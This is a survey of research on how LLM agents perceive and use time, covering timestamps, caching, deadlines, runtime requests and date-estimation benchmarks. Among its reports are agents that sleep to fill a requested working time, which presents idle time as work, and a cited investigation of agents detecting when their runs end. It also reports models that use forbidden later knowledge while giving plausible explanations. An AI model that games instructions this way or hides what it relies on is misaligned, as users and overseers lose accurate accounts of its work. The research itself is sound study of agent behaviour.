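The changing line makes this text about 11 times as expensive. On GPT-6.2 Astra, where reused tokens cost 5% of the normal price instead of 10%, the ratio would be about 20. (Both figures assume that the requests follow each other quickly, since Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes without use by default.)

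A date without a time changes only at midnight, so it rarely causes this problem. For more precise times, OpenAI advises developers to put timestamps at the end of their instructions or in later messages. Timestamps on messages also avoid the problem, as long as the software never rewrites the old ones. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, adding to the conversation leaves the earlier text cached, while changing the system prompt means the whole request has to be processed again.

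Even a timestamp near the end can prevent a match if it falls inside the stored section. Developers can mark where that section stops, and Anthropic says a common mistake is to put the marker after a block whose timestamp changes with every request. The system stores only the version that ends at the marker, so the next request, with its new timestamp, doesn't match.

With OpenAI's newest models, from GPT-6.2 onwards, developers can also put the current time in instructions that the API adds after the conversation instead of before it. These instructions can change at every turn without invalidating the cache, but they apply only to the current request. The model would see the current time but no earlier ones, so it would still need timestamps on the messages to work out how long a user had been away.

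### A signal outside the text

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, avoided the prompt altogether. They fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. At each of 35 places in the model, the signal changes the activity *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*)

where *γ* and *β* depend on the elapsed time. The strength *α* starts at zero, so at first the signal has no effect, and training then adjusts it. The original parameters stayed fixed, and the added ones came to about 0.3% of the total.

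The tasks were multiple-choice questions with four options. In one type, the prompt specified how long a stored result stayed valid, and the model had to choose between reusing and refreshing it. Others involved background jobs, deadlines, usage limits and idle sessions, or several of these.

| How the model received the elapsed time | Correct |
|---|---|
| Signal, after training on the signal | 93.1% |
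| Signal set to zero | 55.1% |
| Signal taken from a different question | 33.2% |
| Text, after training on text | 98.9% |
| Text, without training | 37.4% |
| Not at all, without training | 37.3% |

Training on ordinary text worked better than the signal. Without training, the written time made no difference in this small model, although the prompt contained everything needed for the answer. Larger models may behave differently.

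The main arguments for the signal are security and control. A timestamp in the text can be missing, lost in a long prompt, or faked by a user, while users can't change a signal from a trusted clock. When Siavoshian and colleagues put a wrong time in the text and the right one in the signal, the trained model followed the signal in 91% of cases. But the model also follows the signal when the clock is wrong. When they gave it another question's signal, it usually chose the action that fit the wrong time.

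The model also didn't fully learn the general rule. Its training data included usage limits only in combination with other conditions, and its score fell to 50.7% on questions about usage limits alone. A few lines of ordinary code answer every question in the test correctly, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using code for simple checks like these.

### Deciding whether old information needs refreshing

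Code can't always determine whether a fact is out of date, because many facts have no stated expiry time. If a user asks again about the wait at a restaurant, an agent can repeat its earlier answer after three seconds but should check again after three hours.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset for testing whether agents rely on an earlier tool result or call a tool again. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, and each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer either way. In some scenarios the agent can only look things up, while in others it can also act, for example by booking a flight that the user later asks about.

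The researchers wrote example conversations by hand, and GPT-4o generated more from them. GPT-4.1 then filtered out the poor ones, and people checked the rest. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the time gap before the last question. The table gives the average gaps.

| How fast the information changes | Scenarios | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
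| Slowly | 29 | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | 25 | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | 22 | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

This gives 5,592 versions. At least five people judged each one, choosing between a direct answer and a new tool call, with two options in between for those who were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference. They report 1,112 for a new call and 1,904 for a direct answer, but these counts may be swapped because the paper describes the scoring inconsistently.

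The score gives both groups equal weight, so it doesn't depend on which is larger:

balanced score = ½ × [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

When people wanted a new call, TP counts the cases where the model made one and FN the cases where it didn't. When people wanted a direct answer, TN counts the cases where the model made no call and FP the cases where it made one. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other, for a score of 50%.

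Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from OpenAI and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, most scored near 50% and the best scored just above 55%. This was almost inevitable, because the three versions of a conversation were then identical.

With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved, but no model reached 65%. A model scores 65% if it calls the tool 30 percentage points more often when people want a new call than when they don't. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, both when people wanted a new call and when the old answer was still good.

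Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. In a separate test, the software did the subtraction and added a note such as "2 minutes passed" to the message. Most models did not improve, and the rest gained at most 4 points.

The models' reasoning suggests that they often don't consider the time. Across six Qwen3 models, at most about 3% of the written reasoning included a timestamp, and between 9% and 16% contained any time-related word. Letting a model reason before answering hardly improved its score.

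The models seem to have treated the length of a conversation as a sign of how much time had passed, though it is a poor one. They called tools more often in conversations with more turns, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at gaps of about three minutes and about three days.

Some models' actions also contradicted their reasoning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 61% of unnecessary calls followed reasoning that ended in a decision to answer directly. The share was below 8% for the three largest models, so this is mainly a weakness of small models.

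### What prompting and training changed

Telling models in the system prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt, with examples of when a gap does and doesn't justify a new call, substantially raised the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Those two could evidently apply a rule about time once they were given one, which suggests that they had failed to come up with such a rule on their own.

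Further training helped much more. Cheng and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. They gave more weight to clear human preferences than to close ones. All five models they trained, none larger than 8 billion parameters, improved greatly on 26 scenarios not used in training. But these scenarios had the same nine kinds of gap as the training scenarios, so the models may partly have learned which gaps usually call for a check.

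The low scores may not come only from a failure to understand time. The human judges saw all three gaps together, which made it obvious that the gap mattered, while each model saw one version at a time. The balanced score also treats an unnecessary check and a missed check as equally bad. Rechecking baggage rules unnecessarily wastes a second, but relying on an old reading from an intensive-care monitor could harm a patient, so a developer might reasonably prefer a model that checks too often.

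The models are also old, so the results may not hold for current ones. Since training improved the results, newer models could probably do much better if developers trained them on such decisions.

### Negotiating against a deadline

While TicToc only requires an agent to account for time that has already passed, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether agents change their behaviour as time runs out. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on terms such as salary, holidays and a start date. Each side had private values for the options, and some trades benefited both.

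The agents had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software subtracted time for their words as if they were speaking aloud at 150 words a minute. One group was told the limit only at the start, while the other also saw the seconds left at every turn.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal when the agents were told the time limit only once. When they received updates on the time left, 97 of 300 (32%) ended in a deal. The final offers were worth about the same in both groups, but the agents that received updates were far more likely to accept one.

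The model was able to negotiate. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. A turn limit is easier because the agent can count turns exactly, and a message counts as one turn regardless of its length.

Reminding the model at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, without giving a number, produced more deals than the countdown. The reminder appeared from the first turn, when the deadline wasn't yet close, so it gave the model less information about the time than the countdown did, but it added an instruction to act. The result shows that part of the model's problem was acting on information about the time, though an agent that is always told to hurry would probably do worse on tasks that reward patience.

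Sehgal and colleagues then tried two other aids with three models. One repeated the total time limit at every turn, and the other told the agent to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, compared with stating the limit once. The last column has two figures because the researchers repeated that condition alongside each aid.

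| Model | Total limit repeated | Agent estimates the time | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28, +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21, +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9, +19 |

Telling the models how much time was left was the only approach that helped all three. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did even better when it had to estimate the time itself. The agents could do this in this game because they had the speaking speed and the words, so they could apply the token-time equation to most of the delay. Making the estimate may also have helped in the same way as the urgent reminder, by bringing up the deadline just before the model chose.

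The countdown helped less consistently across a wider set of models, with a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without updates, so the test provides little evidence about its sense of time. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed about 31% of deals either way. With reasoning on, it wrote around 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and ran out of time after a few turns. The test also had no human comparison, and people who hear a deadline only once may miss it too.

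### Training a model to use a timer

Sehgal and colleagues gave the agent the time directly, whereas an agent with a clock tool has to call the tool to get it. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool that reports elapsed seconds and asked them to solve problems in 75% of the time they normally took. The table shows how often they finished in time and how often they called the tool at least once. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions.

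| Model | AIME: in time | AIME: used timer | GPQA: in time | GPQA: used timer | MATH: in time | MATH: used timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 40% | 48% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 53% | 36% | 94% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 27% | 34% | 52% | 46% | 26% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

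GPT-5.1 mostly did not use the timer. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it on every problem but still finished late on two-thirds of the AIME problems, so it often failed to shorten its work despite checking the time.

TimelyLM-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that Ma and colleagues trained in two stages. It first learned from examples in which a larger model solved problems with a timer. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. For a task that takes time *t* with a limit of *T*, the reward was

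- 0 if *t* > *T*
- *r*₀ if the answer was in time but wrong
- *r*₀ + *r* + *λ* sin(π*t*/2*T*) if it was in time and right

Here *r*₀ is a fixed reward for an on-time answer in the right format, *r* is the reward for accuracy, and *λ* sets the size of the bonus for using the available time. A correct answer at half the time limit earns 71% of that bonus, and one at 90% earns 99%, so the model gains almost nothing by waiting any longer.

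Most of the improvement came from the examples, which alone raised the share of AIME problems finished in time from 30% to 47%. Adding the timed reward raised it to 53%, a gain of probably just two problems, since the percentages suggest a set of 30. On MATH, the reward did not raise the share above the 56% reached with the examples alone. But TimelyLM-8B also wrote longer reasoning when it had more time, which the ordinary Qwen models hardly did.

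Finishing more problems on time didn't always raise accuracy by much. On AIME, TimelyLM-8B finished 23 percentage points more of the problems on time than Qwen3-8B, but its accuracy was only 7 points higher, at 33% compared with 27%. On MATH, accuracy rose by 10 points, slightly more than the increase in the share of problems finished on time. MATH problems are easier, so a hurried answer is more likely to be right.

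A reward for using up time could also teach a model to stall. In one published example, TimelyLM-8B had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer twice and answered after 1.36 seconds, so it did not always stall.

### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a given time rather than finish before a limit. They added an instruction to each of AgentTime's 222 tasks to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did every task in three separate sessions, each with a different requested time. The three times were usually a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours.

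The agents could check the time throughout, by running a command on most tasks and by using a clock tool the researchers supplied for the exam questions. Runs did not stop automatically at the requested time, but a hidden limit ended them at twice the longest time requested for that task. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Change in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
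|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |

The last column compares runs of the same task, which matters because the researchers requested longer times for harder tasks, and those take longer anyway. Fable's slope is 0.24 within a task. Pooling all tasks raises it to 0.59, which overstates how strongly Fable responds to the request.

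Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, with a slope of 0.77. On one programming contest problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

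The 5% margin is strict for short requests. At 75 seconds, it allows an error of less than 4 seconds, and one more step can easily take longer than that. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. If only shortfalls of more than 5% count as misses, as they would for a user who only wants the agent to work at least as long as asked, the success rates are 97% for Astra, 87% for Sol and 45% for Fable.

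Astra was much less accurate when it forecast its own runtime. To fill a requested time, an agent can keep checking the clock and stop when the time is up, without predicting how long the task will take.

### Model or harness

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, which might have caused the gap between them. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's harness on 34 tasks and compared 98 runs of each combination of model and harness.

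| Model | Harness | On time | Typical deviation | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.1 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.3 | 0.78 |

Most of the difference in slope comes from the model, which accounts for about 0.7, while the harness accounts for about 0.15. Astra's on-time rate fell from 61% to 27%, but nearly all of that fall reflects the narrow margin, since its typical deviation rose only from 1.1 to 1.3. Slower service may also explain part of the fall, because the swapped runs went through a different provider. In 20 runs repeated in Codex through that provider, Astra was on time in 7 instead of 12.

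Fable overran partly because it started counting too late. It tended to do most of its thinking before looking at the clock, then measure the requested time from that reading. In the run described earlier, it was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before its first tool call, which was to check the clock. It answered at 15 minutes, far too late even when measured from that check. When asked to spend 20 minutes on the same question, it finished in 9.5.

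A clock tool that gives only the current time can't correct this mistake, because it doesn't show when the job began. A timestamp on the user's message would supply the start time, or the tool could report the time since the message arrived. Neither change would make the agent check the clock earlier, so if the agent is to meet requests to work for a short time, the harness should probably add the elapsed time to the text the agent reads.

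### Filling the time and using it

An agent can end on time without having worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time, on tasks other than exam questions. In 11 runs it was still working near the end, meaning that the result changed in the last fifth of the run or that a job it needed was running. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

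Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable was still working in all 4 of its runs, but 4 is too few to show that it behaves better. On one exam question, it had an answer after about 20 seconds and then checked the clock repeatedly until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

Rechecking work can be useful, and it is hard to tell from a transcript when it stops helping. Sleeping is a clearer failure to follow an instruction to work, although the instruction makes little sense once the agent has answered the question. Most users would rather have the answer immediately. An agent that finishes early could say so and ask whether to continue, which would also avoid presenting time spent sleeping as work.

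Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that control over runtime also has safety implications. They cite a September 2026 investigation into agents, reportedly from internal OpenAI runs, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. They add that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors.

More time usually didn't improve the score. The longest request for a task was usually 16 times the shortest, but the score stayed the same for 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent. It rose for 23% to 25% and fell for most of the remaining one in eight or so. A longer request shouldn't make the work worse, so most of the falls are probably due to chance, and a similar number of the rises may be too.

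Many of the tasks are marked only as pass or fail, which hides smaller improvements, and an agent that already has full marks can't raise its score. Agents also often ignored the shortest time requests and took as long as they needed, so their working times differed less than the requested times. Extra time clearly helped on some tasks. On one that involved operating a desktop computer, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

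## Designing a test of date and duration estimates

Several published results on time estimates are hard to interpret because of how researchers set up the tests. In Garikaparthi's study, for example, a ten-minute limit probably cut off GPT-4o's longest runs. A tester can avoid most such problems by making a few decisions before the first run.

### Six steps, in order

1. Decide which evidence the model may use. If an agent can run a clock command, the test measures whether it looks up the time and subtracts correctly. If it can't, the test measures how well it guesses. The two scores aren't comparable, so the tester should list everything the model can see, including dates in the system prompt, timestamps, tools and web search.

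2. Search the transcript for leaked clock readings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found clues about time in every transcript they examined, and removing such clues in stages shows how much the estimates depend on them. In a date test, the search has to cover text that the tester didn't write, such as the date that OpenAI's servers add to GPT-5.1's instructions.

3. Keep the true timer outside the agent's reach. For AgentTime, a separate program started a timer when it delivered the task and stopped it when the session ended. The timer was monotonic, meaning that it only counts forwards and ignores changes to the computer's date setting. The agents could check the time inside their own environment, but they couldn't see or change the official measurement. The researchers also removed the benchmarks' usual time limits, which would otherwise have decided how long some runs lasted.

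4. Ask for the estimate in a separate session or a copy. A forecast should come from a session that never does the task, so that the agent can't fit the work to it, and an estimate of time spent from a copy of the finished session. Copies also let the tester ask the question in several ways without one answer influencing the next.

5. Repeat the runs. AgentTime mostly ran each task once per requested time, so a single task's result mixes the agent's response to the request with chance. Setting the *temperature* (how much randomness the software uses in picking tokens) to zero doesn't solve this. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US growth figures. At temperature zero, only 42% of pairs of replies to the same prompt began with the same 50 characters, and the estimates varied almost as much as at the default setting.

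6. Record the serving speed. Suppose an agent forecasts 10 minutes and takes 20, writing 48,000 tokens at 40 a second. At 80 a second, the forecast would have been exactly right. Without the speed and the token count, nobody can tell whether the agent misjudged the work or the server was slow. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 of Fable 5.1's runs through another provider, its typical deviation from the requested time fell from 3.8 to 3.0. Moving Fable to another harness had changed it by about as much.

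The tester should also decide in advance how to score unusable answers. Two of Fable's 216 numerical forecasts in AgentTime were zero minutes, which is an infinite error when the score is a ratio. Dropping such answers rewards an agent for avoiding hard questions, so the tester should report the number dropped alongside the score.

Choosing tasks based on earlier results can bias a comparison. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared harnesses on six of the 18 exam questions, chosen because Fable had missed a requested time on them in Claude Code. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, so fresh runs in Codex would tend to look better even if the harness made no difference, as they acknowledge.

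### Baselines an estimate must beat

The simplest baseline is a constant guess. Suppose five tasks take 2, 5, 10, 30 and 120 minutes. Always answering "10 minutes", the median, gives a typical deviation of a factor of about 3.2. If the tasks took 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 minutes, the same answer would give about 1.1. An agent with a typical deviation of 2 would therefore beat the constant guess on the first set but do much worse than it on the second. The constant should come from other tasks of the same kind, since the agent doesn't see the true durations either.

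A baseline with a separate constant for each kind of task is harder to beat, because it already accounts for the difference between exam questions and research projects.

For estimates made after a run, the baseline is a prediction of runtime from transcript length. The tester measures how runtime grows with the number of events in one set of runs, then uses that relationship to predict runtime in another set from the same harness. This baseline is hard to beat, because event counts tracked runtime slightly better than agents' own reports did in both Claude Code and Codex. The tester can check whether the reports add information by seeing if the prediction improves when they are combined with the event count.

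Estimates made partway through a job can compete with simple extrapolation. Lin and colleagues used this rule in a simulated warehouse business that runs for a fixed number of turns:

remaining use = (use so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − use so far

The rule assumes that an agent will keep using resources at its average rate so far, so if it has spent $30,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the rule predicts that it will spend another $90,000. The models' estimates of the storage space they would need were usually more accurate than the rule's, especially early in the run, but their cost estimates often were not.

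The baseline for estimating today's date is the training cutoff plus a fixed delay. Twelve months is a reasonable delay because it allows four months between cutoff and release, plus eight months for half of a 16-month period of use. Claude Sonnet 4's published cutoff was January 2025, so this baseline gives January 2026. Anthropic offered the model from May 2025 to June 2026, so the baseline was never off by more than eight months.

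The tester can calculate two baseline dates by adding the delay to the published cutoff and to the cutoff the model gives for itself. If only the first baseline is more accurate than the model's own estimate of the date, the model has misjudged where its knowledge ends. If the second is also more accurate, the model probably allowed too little time between its cutoff and the question.

### Scoring a date given as a range

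A model without a clock should answer with a range, and the score has to reward ranges that are both narrow and right. The *interval score* does this by adding a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

score = width + (2/*α*) × distance missed

Here *α* is the intended probability that the true date falls outside the range. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range misses the true date. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores, in months, for four answers when the true date is December 2026.

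| Answer | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2025 | 6 | 12 | 6 + 120 = 126 |
| January 2020 to January 2030 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| June 2026 to June 2027 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| January 2027 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Because of the factor of ten, the best strategy is to give an honest 80% range. Extending the later end of the range by a month always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 10 if the true date lies beyond that end. The extra month is therefore worth adding as long as the chance of a later date is above 10%. The same applies to the earlier end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side that the true date falls outside it.

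The last row shows why one question isn't enough. "January 2027" scores slightly better than the sensible range, but only because it was nearly right. In the earlier example, where the current date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 16-month period, always naming the middle would score 40 on average, compared with 16 for giving the whole period and 14.4 for giving the 80% range.

For durations, the score works better on a logarithmic scale, because errors are ratios. A range of 10 to 40 minutes is two doublings wide. If the task takes 80 minutes, the range misses by one doubling, and the score is 12: 2 for the width plus 10 for the miss.

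### Coverage over many questions

*Coverage* is the share of ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges, it should be close to 80%. With 100 independent questions, chance alone typically moves the result by 4 percentage points, so 75% would be unremarkable. With 20 questions, coverage of 65% (13 of 20) would be only weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

A tester needs many models or many true dates to get independent results on date estimates. Asking one model for the date 100 times on the same day tests it against only one true date, and if its ranges are similar, nearly all of them will contain that date or nearly all will miss it. The tester can add true dates by building conversations around dated files from different months. Without a clue to the date, a model's answers can't depend on the day it is asked, so the tester can also collect them once and score them against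 every month in which the model was in service, though this still tests only one model.

Estimates from the same run aren't independent. Lin and colleagues asked for a new estimate at each step of a run, which produced up to 3,715 possible questions per model on software tasks. They used at most 512, spread across short and long runs, so that a few very long runs wouldn't dominate the result.

Coverage is hard to interpret without the width of the ranges. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate how many more tokens it would need to solve a puzzle. Coverage was 26% after training on narrow target ranges and over 90% after training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide, but the middle of the wide ranges was typically off by 170% of the true amount. A model estimating the date could reach exactly 80% coverage by answering "between 1900 and 2100" four times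 out of five and giving an obviously wrong date the fifth time. The interval score would penalise both the very wide ranges and the wrong date.

### Tests that state a false date

A tester can also give the model a date and see what changes when the date is false. Economists have a practical reason to do this, because a model given US economic figures from 2005 and asked to forecast the 2006 interest rate may repeat the actual rate from its training data. Researchers often tell the model to ignore later knowledge and then treat accurate forecasts as evidence of skill.

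*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether this instruction works. Its paired prompts differed only in the dates of the figures and the forecast.

| Part of the prompt | Real date | False date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Latest growth, inflation and interest rate | 3.6%, 3.5%, 3.0% | The same |
| Ignore knowledge after (first test) | 15 May 2002 | The same |
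| Ignore knowledge after (second test) | 15 May 2005 | The same |

A model that used only the figures and its older knowledge should give the same forecasts for both dates. The first test checks for knowledge from after the limit. Its three-year gap is meant to exclude background knowledge of the period, such as what the central bank was doing at the time. The second test has no gap, so it can detect either kind of knowledge.

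The researchers tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 real dates from 2005 to 2025. The models forecast interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. To compare two sets of forecasts, the researchers measured the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, then shuffled the forecasts between the sets 10,000 times to see how often a gap that large arose by chance. All three models failed both tests on all three quantities, even after a correction for testing so many dates.

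The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts, but when the date was changed to 2030, they put more emphasis on inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for the real date often seemed reasonable and mentioned no forbidden events, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

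Some leaks were explicit. In the second test, one of Qwen3's inflation forecasts relied on the fall in oil prices in "late 2008 and early 2009", although the given date was 15 August 2008. Crane and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its estimates of economic figures for one quarter seemed to draw on the next quarter's figures, even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore them.

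The two sets of forecasts could also differ because the models react to the date itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit to August 2025, near the models' release, and tried different future dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and false dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but large differences remained when the real and false dates had the same month. For the most recent figures, from February 2025, the effect of the date was about as large as the difference found in the test, so that result is less reliable.

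Neither passing nor failing the first test is conclusive. A model could pass even if it used knowledge from after the limit in both forecasts. It could also fail because it mistook today's date for the knowledge limit, which would let it use three extra years of knowledge. The second test avoids that confusion because its real date and its knowledge limit are the same.

### Obeying a date and reasoning from it

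*Prompted cutoffs*, in which the prompt tells a model to answer as if its training had ended earlier, work better on some kinds of question than others, so one correct answer proves little. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao and colleagues found that models usually switched to the older answer on the 675 questions about facts, but much less often on the 689 about indirect consequences of later events. On 303 questions about the meanings of words, the success rate averaged 70%. For example, a model told to assume a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.

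On facts and consequences, Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the prompt changed the model's answer, even if the new answer was wrong. Asai and colleagues scored the indirect questions for both change and correctness, using the same basic prompt. GPT-4o's answer changed in 56.7% of cases and was correct in 50.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 51.4% and 39.0%.

The choice of questions may matter even more. GPT-4o succeeded with this prompt 14.4% of the time in the original study, compared with 56.7% under the same rule in the later one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, because a model can't set aside an event it never knew about. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

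Asai and colleagues also built a test of 900 historical events, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The model is asked whether the event ever occurred. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 67% of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 75% when it fell nine years earlier. But the right answer is "no" at every cutoff, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Adding events from before the cutoff, for which the right answer is "yes", would fix this.

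A model told that it is 2029 can answer "2029" by copying the number from its prompt. To show that the model reasons from the date, a test needs some questions whose answers depend on the date without asking for it, and others whose answers shouldn't change with the date. The two stated dates below share a day and month, so a seasonal effect can't explain a difference in the answers.

| Question | Prompt gives 10 January 2027 | Prompt gives 10 January 2029 |
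|---|---|---|
| What year is it? | 2027 | 2029 |
| My passport expires in March 2028. Is it still valid? | Yes | No |
| Search for this year's tax rates. | Searches for 2027 | Searches for 2029 |
| What is 17 × 24? | 408 | 408 |

A model that gets the first row right and the next two wrong uses the stated date only when the question is about the date. The small OLMo 2 model described earlier was an extreme case. It usually gave the stated year, but its verbs almost never matched that year. The last row measures how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to the date. A perfect score on all four rows would show only that a model handles these uses of the date, so a full test needs many kinds of question.

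### Remaining budgets and remaining time

BAGEN, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, measures how well agents predict the resources they will still need. The researchers first recorded a complete run with no budget limit. They then showed the same model the run up to each step, with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". They didn't ask during the original run because each estimate would have used tokens.

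The table shows how often the ranges contained the true amount in runs that succeeded, from the worst to the best of five models.

| Task | What the model estimated | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Tokens | 6.5% | 44.3% |
| Answering questions by searching | Tokens | 0% | 36.5% |
| Box-pushing puzzles | Tokens | 8.8% | 46.4% |
| Running a warehouse | Simulated weeks, dollars and storage space | 17.3% | 50.2% |

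Being good at a task didn't guarantee good estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges were right more often (36.5% compared with 23.1%). In all 20 combinations of model and task, misses were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Still, stopping a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

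Unlike the interval score, BAGEN's own score for ranges gives zero to any range that misses, however close it was. A range that contains the true amount *R* gets 1 − width/*R*, or zero if it is wider than *R*. This favours ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the remaining use is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. A range of 600 to 1,400 contains the true amount 80% of the time and would average about 0.15. A range of 950 to 1,500 would average about 0.30, though it contains the true amount only 55% of the time. A model trained to maximise this score would therefore learn to give ranges with low coverage.

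BAGEN found that agents underestimate, while most runtime forecasts in AgentTime were too long. Both results can hold because BAGEN doesn't measure wall-clock time. Three of its tasks use tokens, and as explained earlier, an agent can underestimate tokens while overestimating minutes. In its warehouse task, 12 turns cover 24 simulated weeks, however long each turn takes. BAGEN's models also knew how much they had already used, while AgentTime's agents made their forecasts before starting. To find out whether the two errors occur together, a tester could ask an agent to forecast both tokens and minutes before each task, then record the actual tokens, minutes and serving speed.
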